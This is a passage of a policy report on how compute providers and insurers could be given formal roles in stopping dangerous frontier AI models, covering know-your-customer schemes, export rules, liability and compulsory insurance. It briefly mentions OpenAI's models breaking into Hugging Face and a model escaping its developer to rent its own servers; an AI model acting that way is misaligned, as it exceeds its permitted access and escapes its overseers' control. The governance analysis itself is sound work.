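Developers have the opposite motive, and suppliers should test their replies in the same way. If a developer says other models can do the same thing, an independent laboratory can check that in a day, provided it gets the prompts.

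## Proposals to give cloud and chip firms a formal role

Even a supplier that has tested a warning carefully acts on its own account, because no law has made the decision its job. Since 2023 researchers, legislators and officials have proposed formal duties, mostly for compute providers, which keep their machines and can stop serving a customer at any time. Depending on the proposal, a firm would have to:

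- keep records of its largest customers and how much compute they use;
- report customers who meet criteria that officials have set;
- obey an official order to stop serving a customer;
- decide for itself whether a customer's model is too dangerous to support.

Each duty requires more judgement than the one before. Billing staff could keep the records, but a firm that has to decide on its own needs people who can tell whether a model's instructions for making a pathogen would work. Most proposals would only require firms to report or obey orders. The federal measures that got furthest cover only foreign customers.

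### Checking customers as banks do

American banks must identify their customers and those customers' owners, and report suspicious payments. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require compute providers to do something similar for both American and foreign customers. Microsoft had already called for such a scheme.

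The scheme would apply once a customer's total use passed a threshold, which Egan and Heim suggested setting at the amount of compute used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4. Providers could track use in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour), which they already record for billing. They would get alerts when a customer reached, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. If a customer reached the threshold without completing the identity checks, the provider would end that customer's access.

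An H100 running at 35% of its peak performs about 1.3 × 10^18 operations an hour. If the threshold were 10^26 operations, the figure in California's SB 53, reaching it would take about 79 million chip-hours.

| | Customer with 20,000 H100s | Customer with 220,000 H100s, as at Colossus 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% alert | After 83 days | After 7.5 days |
| 80% alert | After 132 days | After 12 days |
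| Threshold | After 165 days | After 15 days |

Three days is little time to trace the owners of a shell company, but Egan and Heim argue that nobody rents thousands of chips without negotiating with the sales team, so the provider can run the checks before it signs a contract. They also expect few customers to come near the threshold, since most use far less compute than a frontier developer.

The count can overstate the size of the model a customer has trained. Egan and Heim note that experiments and false starts can bring the compute used in developing a model to two to four times that of the final training run. A customer that reaches 10^26 operations may therefore have trained no model larger than 2.5–5 × 10^25 operations. The difference hardly matters for an identity check, but it would matter if crossing the threshold led to a suspension.

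The checks resemble those a bank runs on its customers. The customer would name its directors and anyone who owns at least 25% of it, and outline what the compute is for. The provider would report any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile written by the government. Egan and Heim's examples include a place on a sanctions list, unclear funding, and a request for far more compute than current frontier models need. Only the last would be likely to flag a law-abiding American developer, and none depends on what the developer's model can do.

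They did suggest using the same checks to enforce safety rules if Congress or regulators made any. A provider could now check in minutes whether a large customer had published the safety framework that SB 53 requires, without having to judge the framework's quality.

In the banking precedent, regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston, as did customers' efforts to avoid being reported. Egan and Heim therefore wanted substantial penalties, rewards for whistleblowers, and a Commerce Department unit that could direct a provider to stop serving a customer who broke the scheme's rules.

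### Securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) set out what else a provider could do, describing four roles and assessing whether providers could perform them with the technology of the time.

| Role | What the provider would do | Feasible in 2024? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Securer | Protect customers' models and data from theft | Against opportunists, but not against persistent, well-resourced experts |
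| Record keeper | Keep data on who used how much compute | Yes, and providers already did |
| Verifier | Check customers' identities, and whether their work matches what they have declared | Probably for identity, amount of compute and type of work; not for the training data or safety tests used |
| Enforcer | Restrict or end access for customers who break the rules | For a whole account, but not for one model |

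As verifier, the provider would ask a large customer to declare what it planned to run. Software would compare the declaration with patterns in the hardware's activity, and staff would follow up where the two differed. This takes some technical judgement, but checking whether the customer had told the truth would be easier than judging whether its model was safe.

The limit on enforcement is more serious. A provider that cannot see which machines are running the dangerous model can only suspend the whole account, including harmless research. But a provider that sells the model on its own platform, as Amazon, Microsoft and Google do with Claude, can withdraw that model alone. Heim and colleagues left such platforms out of their definition of a compute provider. These platforms are now a large part of the cloud business, and a revised scheme should probably include them.

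Heim and colleagues also separated enforcement from verification. A provider might act on information it had not gathered itself, such as police intelligence. Similarly, a regulator could receive an outsider's finding, have experts test it and tell the provider to act. The provider would need reliable ways to stop the service and to recognise a genuine order, but it would not need its own biologists to assess the finding.

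The paper also describes a version with no regulator, in which providers add safety conditions to their terms of service and enforce them as they see fit. This is the only part of either proposal that clearly leaves the decision to the firm. Providers can already do it if the customer accepts the terms.

Governments have adopted little of what the two papers propose. The EU's AI Act makes developers, rather than cloud providers, responsible for securing their most powerful models and the physical infrastructure those models run on. In the United States, the papers' ideas came closest to becoming law in an executive order that lasted 15 months.

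### The Commerce Department's identity rule

President Biden's order of October 2023 required anyone with a very large computing cluster to report its existence and location. The threshold was 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100 chips at peak speed. The order also told the Commerce Department to require cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

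In January 2024 the department proposed a rule to carry this out. American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer and report the large training runs. The department could also have barred or restricted accounts held by particular foreigners or in particular countries. Companies would have had to keep records and comply with these restrictions, but not assess anyone's model.

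The draft was much broader than the academic proposals. It would have required identity checks on every foreign customer, even a student in Nairobi renting one small server, but not on a San Francisco company training a frontier model. Heim and colleagues supported the reporting of large training runs, but noted criticism that checking every foreign customer would intrude on privacy, make American cloud companies less competitive and do little against hackers.

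President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and the Commerce Department appears never to have issued a final rule. The department could still revive the identity checks without new legislation, because they also rested on an order Trump signed in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from hiding behind rented American servers.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The department has since imposed a narrower form of customer checking through export controls. A rule from its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in force since 19 November 2026, narrows the exemption for cloud computing that the department had set out in opinions of 2009 and 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. In its announcement, BIS (2026) credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with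 writing the rule.

The limit of about 760 H100s on what an overseas data centre may supply to Chinese companies without a licence comes from this rule. It also covers companies with headquarters in other countries under an American arms embargo, and it binds anyone who exports or transfers chips knowing that a data centre will use them to exceed the limit. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains several provisions meant to prevent evasion:

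- Data centres that work together as one system count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading a customer across buildings.
- A data centre that takes on such a customer after its chips arrive may need a licence then, even if it took no part in the original export.
- Operators already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

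According to its text, quoted in CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), the rule also requires data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence on their customers", including checks on indirect ownership. A factory must already presume that an advanced processor is meant for a data centre, and so falls under the strictest controls, unless it can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster reports that the rule leaves factories fewer ways to rebut this presumption when the chip's designer has no official approval.

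This rule is the closest thing in force to Egan and Heim's scheme, and complying with it takes some investigation because ownership can be hard to trace. Export law treats a company that deliberately avoids learning the facts as if it knew them. But once the company has found a Chinese parent, the decision passes to the Commerce Department. The rule applies to exports, so it appears not to reach a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States.

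An older provision addresses a model's danger more directly, because providers must consider what the model is for. BIS warned in 2025 that providing advanced chips for AI training could require a licence if it might support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China or other embargoed countries, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). The requirement still depends on which country would benefit, so a model that could help anyone make a pathogen would not trigger it merely by being dangerous.

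### The Remote Access Security Act and the Cloud Security Act

The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in Congress, would give the department a firmer legal basis by letting it control remote access to American technology in the same way as exports. The House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to the bill-tracking site The Lobby.

The bill does not list duties for cloud companies. The Commerce Secretary would first have to determine that foreigners' use of an item could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy, and the department would then write the rules. Baker McKenzie infers that the rules might not affect every cloud service. But the bill defines remote access broadly, as a foreign person's use of an item over a network from somewhere other than where the item is, so its wording could cover a foreigner in Seattle using a server in Virginia.

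In the Senate, the House bill went to the Banking Committee. wtfvote.us' *Remote Access Security Act* lists a Senate version, introduced by David McCormick in December 2025, that is before the same committee. PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* shows the House bill still there, and nothing suggests that it has moved since. It is not among the three chip bills that Congress agreed to add to the annual defence bill, although one of those, the AI Overwatch Act, would restrict Chinese firms' remote use of chips abroad. If the Senate does not pass the House bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses.

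Another House bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse of their services to the department but would not require them to. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, a Republican, introduced it in June 2026. Gottheimer said it would give companies "the legal clarity they need", according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). That could help a provider that fears being sued for reporting a customer. But the sponsors were concerned with China renting chips it cannot buy, and a provider with a finding like Amazon's might not qualify for whatever protection the bill offers.

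### California's shutdown clause

The proposal that came closest to asking for judgement about a domestic developer was a clause in California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. It applied to operators of computing clusters above the same 10^20 threshold as Biden's order. Whenever a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, generally one that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million, the operator had to:

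- collect the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose;
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model;
- log the internet addresses used to manage the account;
- keep records for seven years and give them to the Attorney General on request;
- be able to promptly shut down all the resources the customer was using to train or run its models.

The shutdown requirement was unusual because it covered American customers and concerned safety, not espionage. Operators would have had to build the ability to stop a dangerous model, but the clause gave them no new authority to do so and included no rule about when they should act or who could order them to. An operator that received a warning from a researcher would still have had to rely on its contract and its lawyers to decide what to do.

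The maximum penalties were also small, at $50,000 for an operator's first violation and $10 million in total for related violations. Fines of that size might have persuaded a company to keep records, but they would not have influenced a decision about a customer worth billions of dollars a year.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that its rules applied to models based on their size and cost, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He did not single out the cluster clause in his veto message. A year later he signed SB 53, also by Senator Scott Wiener, which imposes no duties on cluster operators.

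### The federal bills on frontier AI

The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act draft are the three bills that would create a federal regulator able to block dangerous models. They appear to place their duties on developers. According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act would require government approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act draft would station evaluators inside AI companies. The FRONTIER Act, in its revised form, would set no binding federal safety standards. None of these provisions gives a compute provider or chipmaker a role of its own. Google and SpaceX rent out servers, but they would have duties only because they develop frontier models.

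A power to block a model could still affect cloud companies indirectly. If the regulator prohibited a release, Amazon could presumably not keep selling the model on its platform. Whether Amazon would also have to stop renting servers to the developer is a separate question, which a regulator would want answered in writing before an emergency.

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed to add language on containing AI systems to the FRONTIER Act. He wanted a committee to take up the bill in September, according to Kelley (2026), *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. None of the three proposals had become law by 4 December.

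Cloud companies would have a part in containing a model that escaped its developer, because the model would need somewhere to run. Egan and Heim noted in 2023 that identity checks could stop an AI system from renting its own servers, because it would have to show that it was a real legal entity. Their threshold for checks is far too high to do this, since a copy of a model can run on a handful of chips. The Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule would have covered small accounts, but only if the holders said they were foreign or otherwise revealed it.

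The table shows what each measure would require of a compute provider.

| Measure | Keep records | Report | Obey an order or licence | Decide for itself | Customers covered | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commerce identity rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Foreign | Proposed in 2024, apparently never finished |
| SB 1047 cluster clause | Yes | On request | Must be able to shut down | Unclear | All above the threshold | Vetoed |
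| Remote Access Security Act | If Commerce requires it | If Commerce requires it | Yes | No | Foreign | Passed the House |
| Cloud Security Act | No | Voluntary | No | Whether to report | Suspected misusers | Introduced |
| Remote-access rule | Yes | Through licence applications | Yes | No | Chinese and other embargoed | In force |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills | Apparently none | Apparently none | Possibly, if the regulator blocks a model | No | Not applicable | Before Congress or in draft |

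### Privacy and confidentiality

Customers rent cloud servers on the understanding that the provider will not look at their code or data. Some providers offer "confidential computing", in which the hardware prevents the provider from seeing them. A duty to inspect customers' code would break that understanding, and foreign governments and companies might take their business elsewhere.

Heim and colleagues reply that billing records already contain the useful information, and that a high threshold limits the scheme to a few large companies. European privacy law mainly protects individuals, so it places far fewer restrictions on data about a company's chip use. For now, they propose that a provider see a customer's code or data only with the customer's consent. In future, confidential computing might let the customer prove particular facts without revealing the rest, much as signed reports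 from chips would.

That answers the objection for individuals, as long as the threshold stays high. It does not work for a rule like the 2024 draft, because a provider that has to check every foreign customer must first find out which customers are foreign, and Anthropic could not do that for its users in June 2026.

It is also a weaker answer for developers, because a record of chip use, together with a declaration of what the chips are for, could reveal when a rival's next model will be ready. Anthropic has warned investors about what Amazon, Google and Microsoft might learn from its orders. The customer could instead send its declaration to the regulator, which would compare it with usage figures from the provider. The regulator would then know the whole industry's plans, and would have to protect that information from spies and leaks.

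### Ways around the provider

A developer could split a large run among several providers so that none of them saw its full size, much as bank customers split a payment to avoid a report. If reaching 10^26 operations took 15 days on 220,000 chips, the developer could rent that many chips from five providers in turn, for three days each. Each provider would count only a fifth of the threshold, which is below even the first alert. Heim and colleagues propose that providers record computing speed as well as total operations, because very few customers ever use 220,000 chips at once, even briefly.

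Egan and Heim also suggested that providers compare customer lists. They mentioned private set intersection, which lets two companies find the names they have in common without revealing the rest. They wanted the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to publish antitrust guidance first, and cited those agencies' earlier assurance that sharing information about cyber threats would not normally raise antitrust concerns.

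The largest developers now divide their work among suppliers for commercial reasons, not to hide it. Anthropic has so many suppliers that each sees only part of its work. A regulator that received reports from all of them could combine the reports to see the whole. This is probably the best argument for making reporting compulsory rather than relying on suppliers' voluntary vigilance.

Developers that own their data centres are harder to fit into these proposals. Both papers would extend the duties to in-house compute, so that Google, for example, could not avoid them by calling its own use internal. Record keeping works fairly well for these companies, because a regulator can inspect the records and compare them with chip purchases and electricity use. Enforcement does not work, because Google would have to cut off its own access. The regulator therefore needs direct power over such a developer,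 and the provider's role as a go-between adds almost nothing.

Compute rules also do little about a model whose weights are public. Eight H100s can run many models but would take more than 1,100 years to perform 10^26 operations, so their use would never trigger a scheme with that threshold. A provider could have identified the developer when the model was trained, but only if the developer rented its chips from a company that the scheme covered. A Chinese laboratory using Chinese data centres would not be identified this way. Even if the developer were identified, another rule would be needed to prevent it from publishing the weights.

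Improving a model after training raises a similar problem, because it can take too little compute to cross a threshold based on training. SB 1047 tried to address this by also covering models modified using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Egan and Heim propose that officials regularly review the threshold and lower it as methods improve.

The remote-access rule avoids the difficulty by limiting how much computing power a customer may use at any one time, whatever the customer does with it. But the limit is low, as 760 H100s would need about 12 years to reach 10^26 operations. That makes sense for customers the government distrusts because of where they are based, but if the limit applied to everyone, it would restrict many companies that will never train a frontier model.

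### Cost to smaller providers

Compliance has been expensive for banks. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial firms in the United States spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. Much of the work, such as writing procedures and training staff, costs a small firm about as much as a large one.

A high threshold spares most small providers extra checks. Reaching 10^26 operations in 90 days takes about 37,000 H100s, so a company with 5,000 could not host such a run and would need only the checks it already makes to get paid. Newer chips are faster, so a run will need fewer of them and the scheme will cover more providers over time. Egan and Heim named Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle and Nvidia as examples of the companies affected, all of which could absorb the cost. Since then, specialist firms such as CoreWeave have grown large enough to be affected too.

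The rule now in force is harder on small firms. A neocloud with a few thousand chips in Malaysia has to trace its customers' ownership, because a single Chinese-owned customer could push it over the limit. It may have to do some of that work anyway if Nvidia is indeed demanding neoclouds' customer lists before allocating chips.

Heim and colleagues expected their scheme to have little effect on competition because it would apply to few companies. A broader scheme could push small providers out of the market for large customers. Developers would then depend even more on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also their competitors.

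## Proposals to give insurers a formal role

An insurer can't shut off an AI project's computers, so refusing cover stops the project only if someone else requires it to be insured. Lawmakers could do this by making it illegal to train or sell a frontier model without insurance. Researchers and insurers have proposed several versions of that rule. They disagree about whether insurers would make developers more careful, and about who should pay for losses too large for any insurer to cover.

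### Insurers as private regulators

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made a well-known case for insurers as regulators in 2012. They pointed out that an insurer has to assess risks and decide which safety measures are worthwhile, as a regulator does, and then verify harms and work out who caused them, as a court does. Insurers do this to make money. According to a blog post from the Institute for Law & AI, an insurer wants to lower its premiums to win customers, and the most direct way is to reduce the risk.

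Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that insurers often have little reason to make their customers safer. If one insurer pays for safety research, a competitor can benefit by offering the same customers a lower premium. Critics also cite insurers that charged too little to gain market share, or that encouraged customers to comply only on paper and hide information.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) tries to work out when each side is right. He expects regulation by insurance to help most with rare disasters that hurt outsiders, because customers already punish a company whose products hurt them. Specialist insurers are best able to change policyholders' behaviour, above all mutuals, which the policyholders own. Even Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialists can be effective.

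An insurer's incentive to improve safety also depends on the liability rule. Under a negligence rule, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, and courts often judge that by what the rest of the industry does. An insurer that covered every developer would have a reason to bring the worst up to the normal standard, but not to raise the standard itself, because a higher standard would make its other customers easier to sue. Strict liability, which makes a developer pay for the harm it causes however careful it was, removes that problem, as workers' compensation law did.

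### What cyber insurance achieved

Advocates often cite cyber insurance. Applicants answer long questionnaires about their security and pay lower premiums if it is good. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* says these requirements raised standards across whole industries. CSIS argues that underwriters determined companies' actual cybersecurity practices more than legislators did.

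Insurers did ask for better security. Showing that this prevented attacks would require comparing break-ins at similar companies with and without cover, but insurers mostly publish figures about their own finances. Trout reports that American cyber insurers had a loss ratio of 32.4% in 2017, the year of NotPetya, so they paid out about a third of their premiums in claims. The ratio rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which he attributes mainly to the pandemic, and then fell. He concludes that insurers priced the total risk fairly well. But they protected themselves by capping or excluding the worst losses, so their profits are weak evidence that customers became safer.

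Cyber insurers have had difficulty telling high-risk customers from low-risk ones, and Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect AI insurers to have the same difficulty. But setting conditions for coverage is easier than setting accurate prices. A cyber insurer can refuse every applicant without multi-factor authentication even if it cannot calculate how much multi-factor authentication reduces the risk.

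### Making developers liable

A liability insurer pays only what its customer owes. The Institute for Law & AI, commenting on a draft report on frontier AI for California, warned that compulsory insurance would achieve little if developers were rarely held liable, because premiums would no longer reflect the harm. Several proposals therefore start by making developers easier to sue:

- The Future of Life Institute (2026) published a model state bill that declares the development, training and release of a frontier model an abnormally dangerous activity, with strict liability for catastrophic harm. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. The Future of Life Institute's summary adds that victims could sue as a group, and that contracts making others cover a frontier developer's losses would be void.
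- The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, treats AI more like an ordinary product. According to its text on Congress.wiki, a victim who alleges a defective design would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk.
- Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
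- The SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, mentions civil penalties, emergency authority to stop dangerous models and freedom for states to go further, but not liability. The liability clause, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, would cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. It might not cover a case where a novice gets a model to help make a pathogen, because the model would be doing what its user asked.

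Critics of strict liability usually object that it would discourage innovation. According to another commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. That does not fully answer the objection, because a developer keeps only part of the value its model creates. If it had to pay for all the harm, it might abandon some projects that would benefit society overall.

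#### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has proposed that courts add punitive damages after smaller accidents to reflect the much larger disaster that the same conduct risked. The added damages are meant to deter disasters that no developer could pay for.

Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, so the expected loss is $100 million. It also carries a 1-in-100 chance of a related accident that does $50 million of damage and ends in a judgment against the developer. No court could collect $1 trillion. But if the court added $10 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, the developer's expected punitive damages would be $100 million (1% of $10 billion), the same as the expected loss from the catastrophe.

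American law would have to change for this to work. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Punitive damages of nine times the $50 million compensation would be $450 million, less than 5% of what the example requires. Weil has some support in *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), where the justices took account of the harm the defendant's conduct could have done. Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened.

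Punitive damages are also hard to combine with insurance. Courts in California and New York do not let insurers pay them, so an insurer there would have no stake in avoiding them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* nevertheless recommends compulsory cover for some uses of AI and larger punitive damages for catastrophic risks that nobody can insure. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, note the opposite argument, that limiting or barring punitive damages would make developers easier to insure.

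### Compulsory cover

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, but he thinks a badly designed insurance mandate would achieve almost nothing. He contrasts two designs.

| | Mandate he expects to fail | Mandate he recommends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must buy cover | Many developers and companies that use AI | The few developers at the frontier |
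| Harms covered | A wide range, mostly small | Named catastrophes |
| Amount | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | None for biological weapons, infrastructure failure and similar disasters |
| Self-insurance through captives | Allowed | Barred |

Under the weaker mandate, Google and Microsoft would go on insuring themselves, and insurers would exclude catastrophes from their policies. Under the stronger one, developers might find no insurer to buy from. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few would cover a developer for a few hundred million dollars, at an annual premium of 6–10% of the policy limit. He thinks the market would probably fail for coverage much above $500 million.

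Trout therefore wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and to threaten them with a joint underwriting association if they don't. Regulators use such associations to make insurers share a risk that none of them wants to cover. Trout prefers a mutual because it would return its surplus to members, could borrow their engineers and would gain from safety research that helped all of them.

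If the premium were 10% of the limit, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, about 1% of what Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure for research and future models in early 2026. The premium alone would give a developer little reason to improve safety. In the earlier illustration of a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss, a $200 million safeguard that halved the chance would save the insurer only about $1 million a year, because its payout would be capped at $2 billion. The insurer would have to influence the developer through the conditions it set and the threat of refusing cover.

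### The nuclear model

Trout modelled his mandate on American nuclear power. In the 1950s, utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, which insurers would not sell. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, and reactor owners must now insure against harm to the public, up to a limit on their liability. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, gives the amounts as of July 2025 in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

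| Layer | Who pays after an accident | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Site insurance | A pool of private insurers | $500 million |
| Industry pool | All reactor owners, up to about $158 million for each of 95 reactors | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge | All reactor owners, up to 5% more | About $750 million |
| Anything further | Congress decides | Not fixed |

The limit on liability for a nuclear accident is therefore about $16.3 billion. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) reports that each reactor's owner pays no more than $24.7 million a year into the industry pool, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. After a severe release of radiation, owners must give up most of their legal defences, so victims avoid a long dispute over fault.

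The act does not say where the money for the last layer would come from, though people often describe it as a government guarantee. No accident has tested this layer. Three Mile Island, the worst accident the act has covered, cost the insurers about $71 million in 1979 and the years of litigation that followed. Critics call the cap on liability a subsidy because owners would not bear the full cost of the worst accidents. Press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service put damage to the public from the Fukushima disaster in Japan at more than $90 billion. The American limit for a similar accident at three reactors would be $47.8 billion.

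The private insurers in the pool, American Nuclear Insurers, employ nuclear engineers who inspect the plants, and the inspections affect each plant's premium. Trout reports that the insurers' ratings correlate with the regulator's findings and with a safety index that the industry normally keeps private. This is better evidence that an insurer can tell safe customers from unsafe ones than cyber insurance offers. However, American Nuclear Insurers needed a monopoly, a mature technology and decades of access to the plants to do this.

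Ordinary American property and liability policies all exclude nuclear accidents, because the Price-Anderson Act covers them. Insurers' AI exclusions would do less harm if a similar scheme covered the excluded losses.

#### Applying it to AI

Trout and colleagues sketch the same layers for frontier AI and give the developers' own mutual a central role. They argue that if every developer had to help pay for one developer's disaster, they would all have a reason to police each other.

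There are far fewer AI developers than nuclear reactors. If the five leading American developers shared a $20 billion pool equally, each would owe $4 billion. Utilities can keep selling electricity after an accident at someone else's reactor, but an AI disaster might cut the value of every developer just when they had to pay, so collecting the money in advance would be safer.

A nuclear accident is also easier to define than an AI incident. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an insurable "AI incident" and how much cover each level of severity requires. Harm involving AI can also be harder to trace to one company than a radiation leak from a known building, because an attacker might have used two developers' models and a search engine.

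### The government as reinsurer

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which made the Treasury the reinsurer for terrorism losses. Insurers must offer terrorism cover, and the government pays 80% of the losses above each insurer's deductible, up to a yearly limit of $100 billion for the whole programme. Insurers pay nothing for this in advance. Trout and colleagues call it a straight subsidy, cite evidence that it has made insured companies less careful, and prefer the nuclear approach, in which the industry pays first.

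A government that promised to cover losses from AI catastrophes could, for example, set security requirements or take a share of the premiums in return. It could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of how much a model helps with weapons or hacking. No private evaluator could run those tests, so the scores would address one of the insurers' main weaknesses. This would work only if the government's testers had enough staff and access to the models.

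The government will probably pay for much of a disaster in any case, because no administration would leave hundreds of thousands of victims without help. Committing in advance at least lets it set conditions. But a promise of public money could also reassure a developer's shareholders and weaken one of the developer's strongest incentives to be careful.

### Standards tied to cover

AIUC sells insurance only to companies that meet AIUC-1, its safety and reliability standard for AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves). Outside evaluators test the agents every quarter. CSIS reports that the voice-AI company ElevenLabs became a named policyholder in February 2026. Insurers set a precedent in 1894, when they founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with the new dangers of electricity.

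The standard covers AI agents that businesses use, and its tests run quarterly, so they are not designed to catch a pathogen-making ability that an outsider finds in the underlying model. According to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*, Anthropic has asked for mandatory checks on AI. Checks on the models themselves would give insurers something more relevant to rely on.

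Several states have considered licensing independent verification organisations. Connecticut will license up to five from July 2027, and a company that passes their checks will be able to use the result as evidence in court. An Ohio bill would go further by presuming that a verified company is not liable for the type of harm the verifier examined. A victim could rebut this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, of lying to the verifier, or of concealing a serious risk discovered after verification. Under the last exception, a developer that hid an outside researcher's warning of such a risk could lose its protection.

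Weil objects that developers would shop for lenient verifiers, as banks shopped among credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that the states would license the verifiers, and that the Connecticut and Ohio measures bar verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. These safeguards address bribery better than they address shopping for leniency, since the developer would still choose and pay its verifier.

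The Ohio bill also gives insurers less reason to inspect a verified developer, because they expect to pay fewer claims if the developer is presumed not liable. Trout and colleagues warn against replacing insurance with blanket immunity for developers that obtain a certificate.

### Brake or accelerator

Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS paper, recommends four measures:

1. A national database of AI incidents, with voluntary, anonymous reports and a legal duty to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure.
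2. A working group of federal officials and state insurance commissioners, to recommend how broad AI exclusions should be, map the gaps in cover, and set a deadline for insurers to state whether each type of policy covers AI.
3. A layered federal backstop like Price-Anderson, with roughly $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions.
4. Licensed independent verifiers, and faster work on the standards they would use.

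Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea of independent verification organisations, paid for the research. The incident database has wider support. Schwarcz and Wolff, who doubt that insurers can regulate AI, also want regulators to collect standardised data. Allen argues that AI incidents need less secrecy than software flaws because a report of a chatbot's mistake does not help attackers. That is true when the mistake is a wrong medical code, but a report of a jailbreak can help attackers repeat it.

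Allen wants insurance to speed up AI rather than slow it down. He contrasts American insurers' exclusions with guidelines that four Chinese government bodies issued in March 2026, which call on insurers to support the adoption of AI. Trout would welcome premiums that slowed developers down, but he says stopping AI development for lack of insurance would be "a pyrrhic victory". Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* finds a benefit in the exclusions themselves, because insurers' reluctance may slow adoption for now but push the industry towards clearer standards.

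Both camps could support most of Allen's list, since an insurer needs good information whether it wants to encourage a project or restrain it. They would disagree about what to do if that information showed a model was dangerous. None of the four measures would require an insurer to withdraw cover, and the backstop is meant to keep cover available.

### Could an insurer refuse, and would that stop the project?

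| Design | Could the insurer refuse because of a safety warning? | Would refusal stop the project? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stricter liability, voluntary cover | Yes, usually at renewal | No, because a rich developer can go uninsured |
| Compulsory cover, competing insurers | Yes | Only if every other insurer refused too |
| Compulsory cover, one mutual | Yes, though the developer's rivals would help decide | Yes, if the law bars uninsured projects |
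| Compulsory cover, joint underwriting association | Probably not, because it exists to keep cover available | Rarely |
| Nuclear-style layers | The insurers of the first layer could | Yes, if a licence depended on cover |
| Government reinsurance | The government could exclude a model from its promise | Only if cover were compulsory and insurers would not sell it alone |
| Standards tied to cover | Yes, if the finding showed a breach of the standard | Only where customers demand the cover |

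A mutual comes closest to an insurer that could stop a project. A developer it refused would have nowhere else to buy cover and would in effect lose its licence, which is an awkward power for a company partly owned by the developer's competitors. American law exempts much of the insurance business from federal antitrust rules, but it does not exempt boycotts, and the developer would probably call the refusal a boycott. A workable law would need to entitle the developer to reasons for the refusal and a quick appeal.

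The insurer would also have to receive the warning in time and have a right to act on it before the annual renewal. A compulsory policy could require the developer to pass on any credible outside finding within days, let the insurer's engineers repeat the test, and allow the insurer to suspend cover if the developer did not fix the problem.

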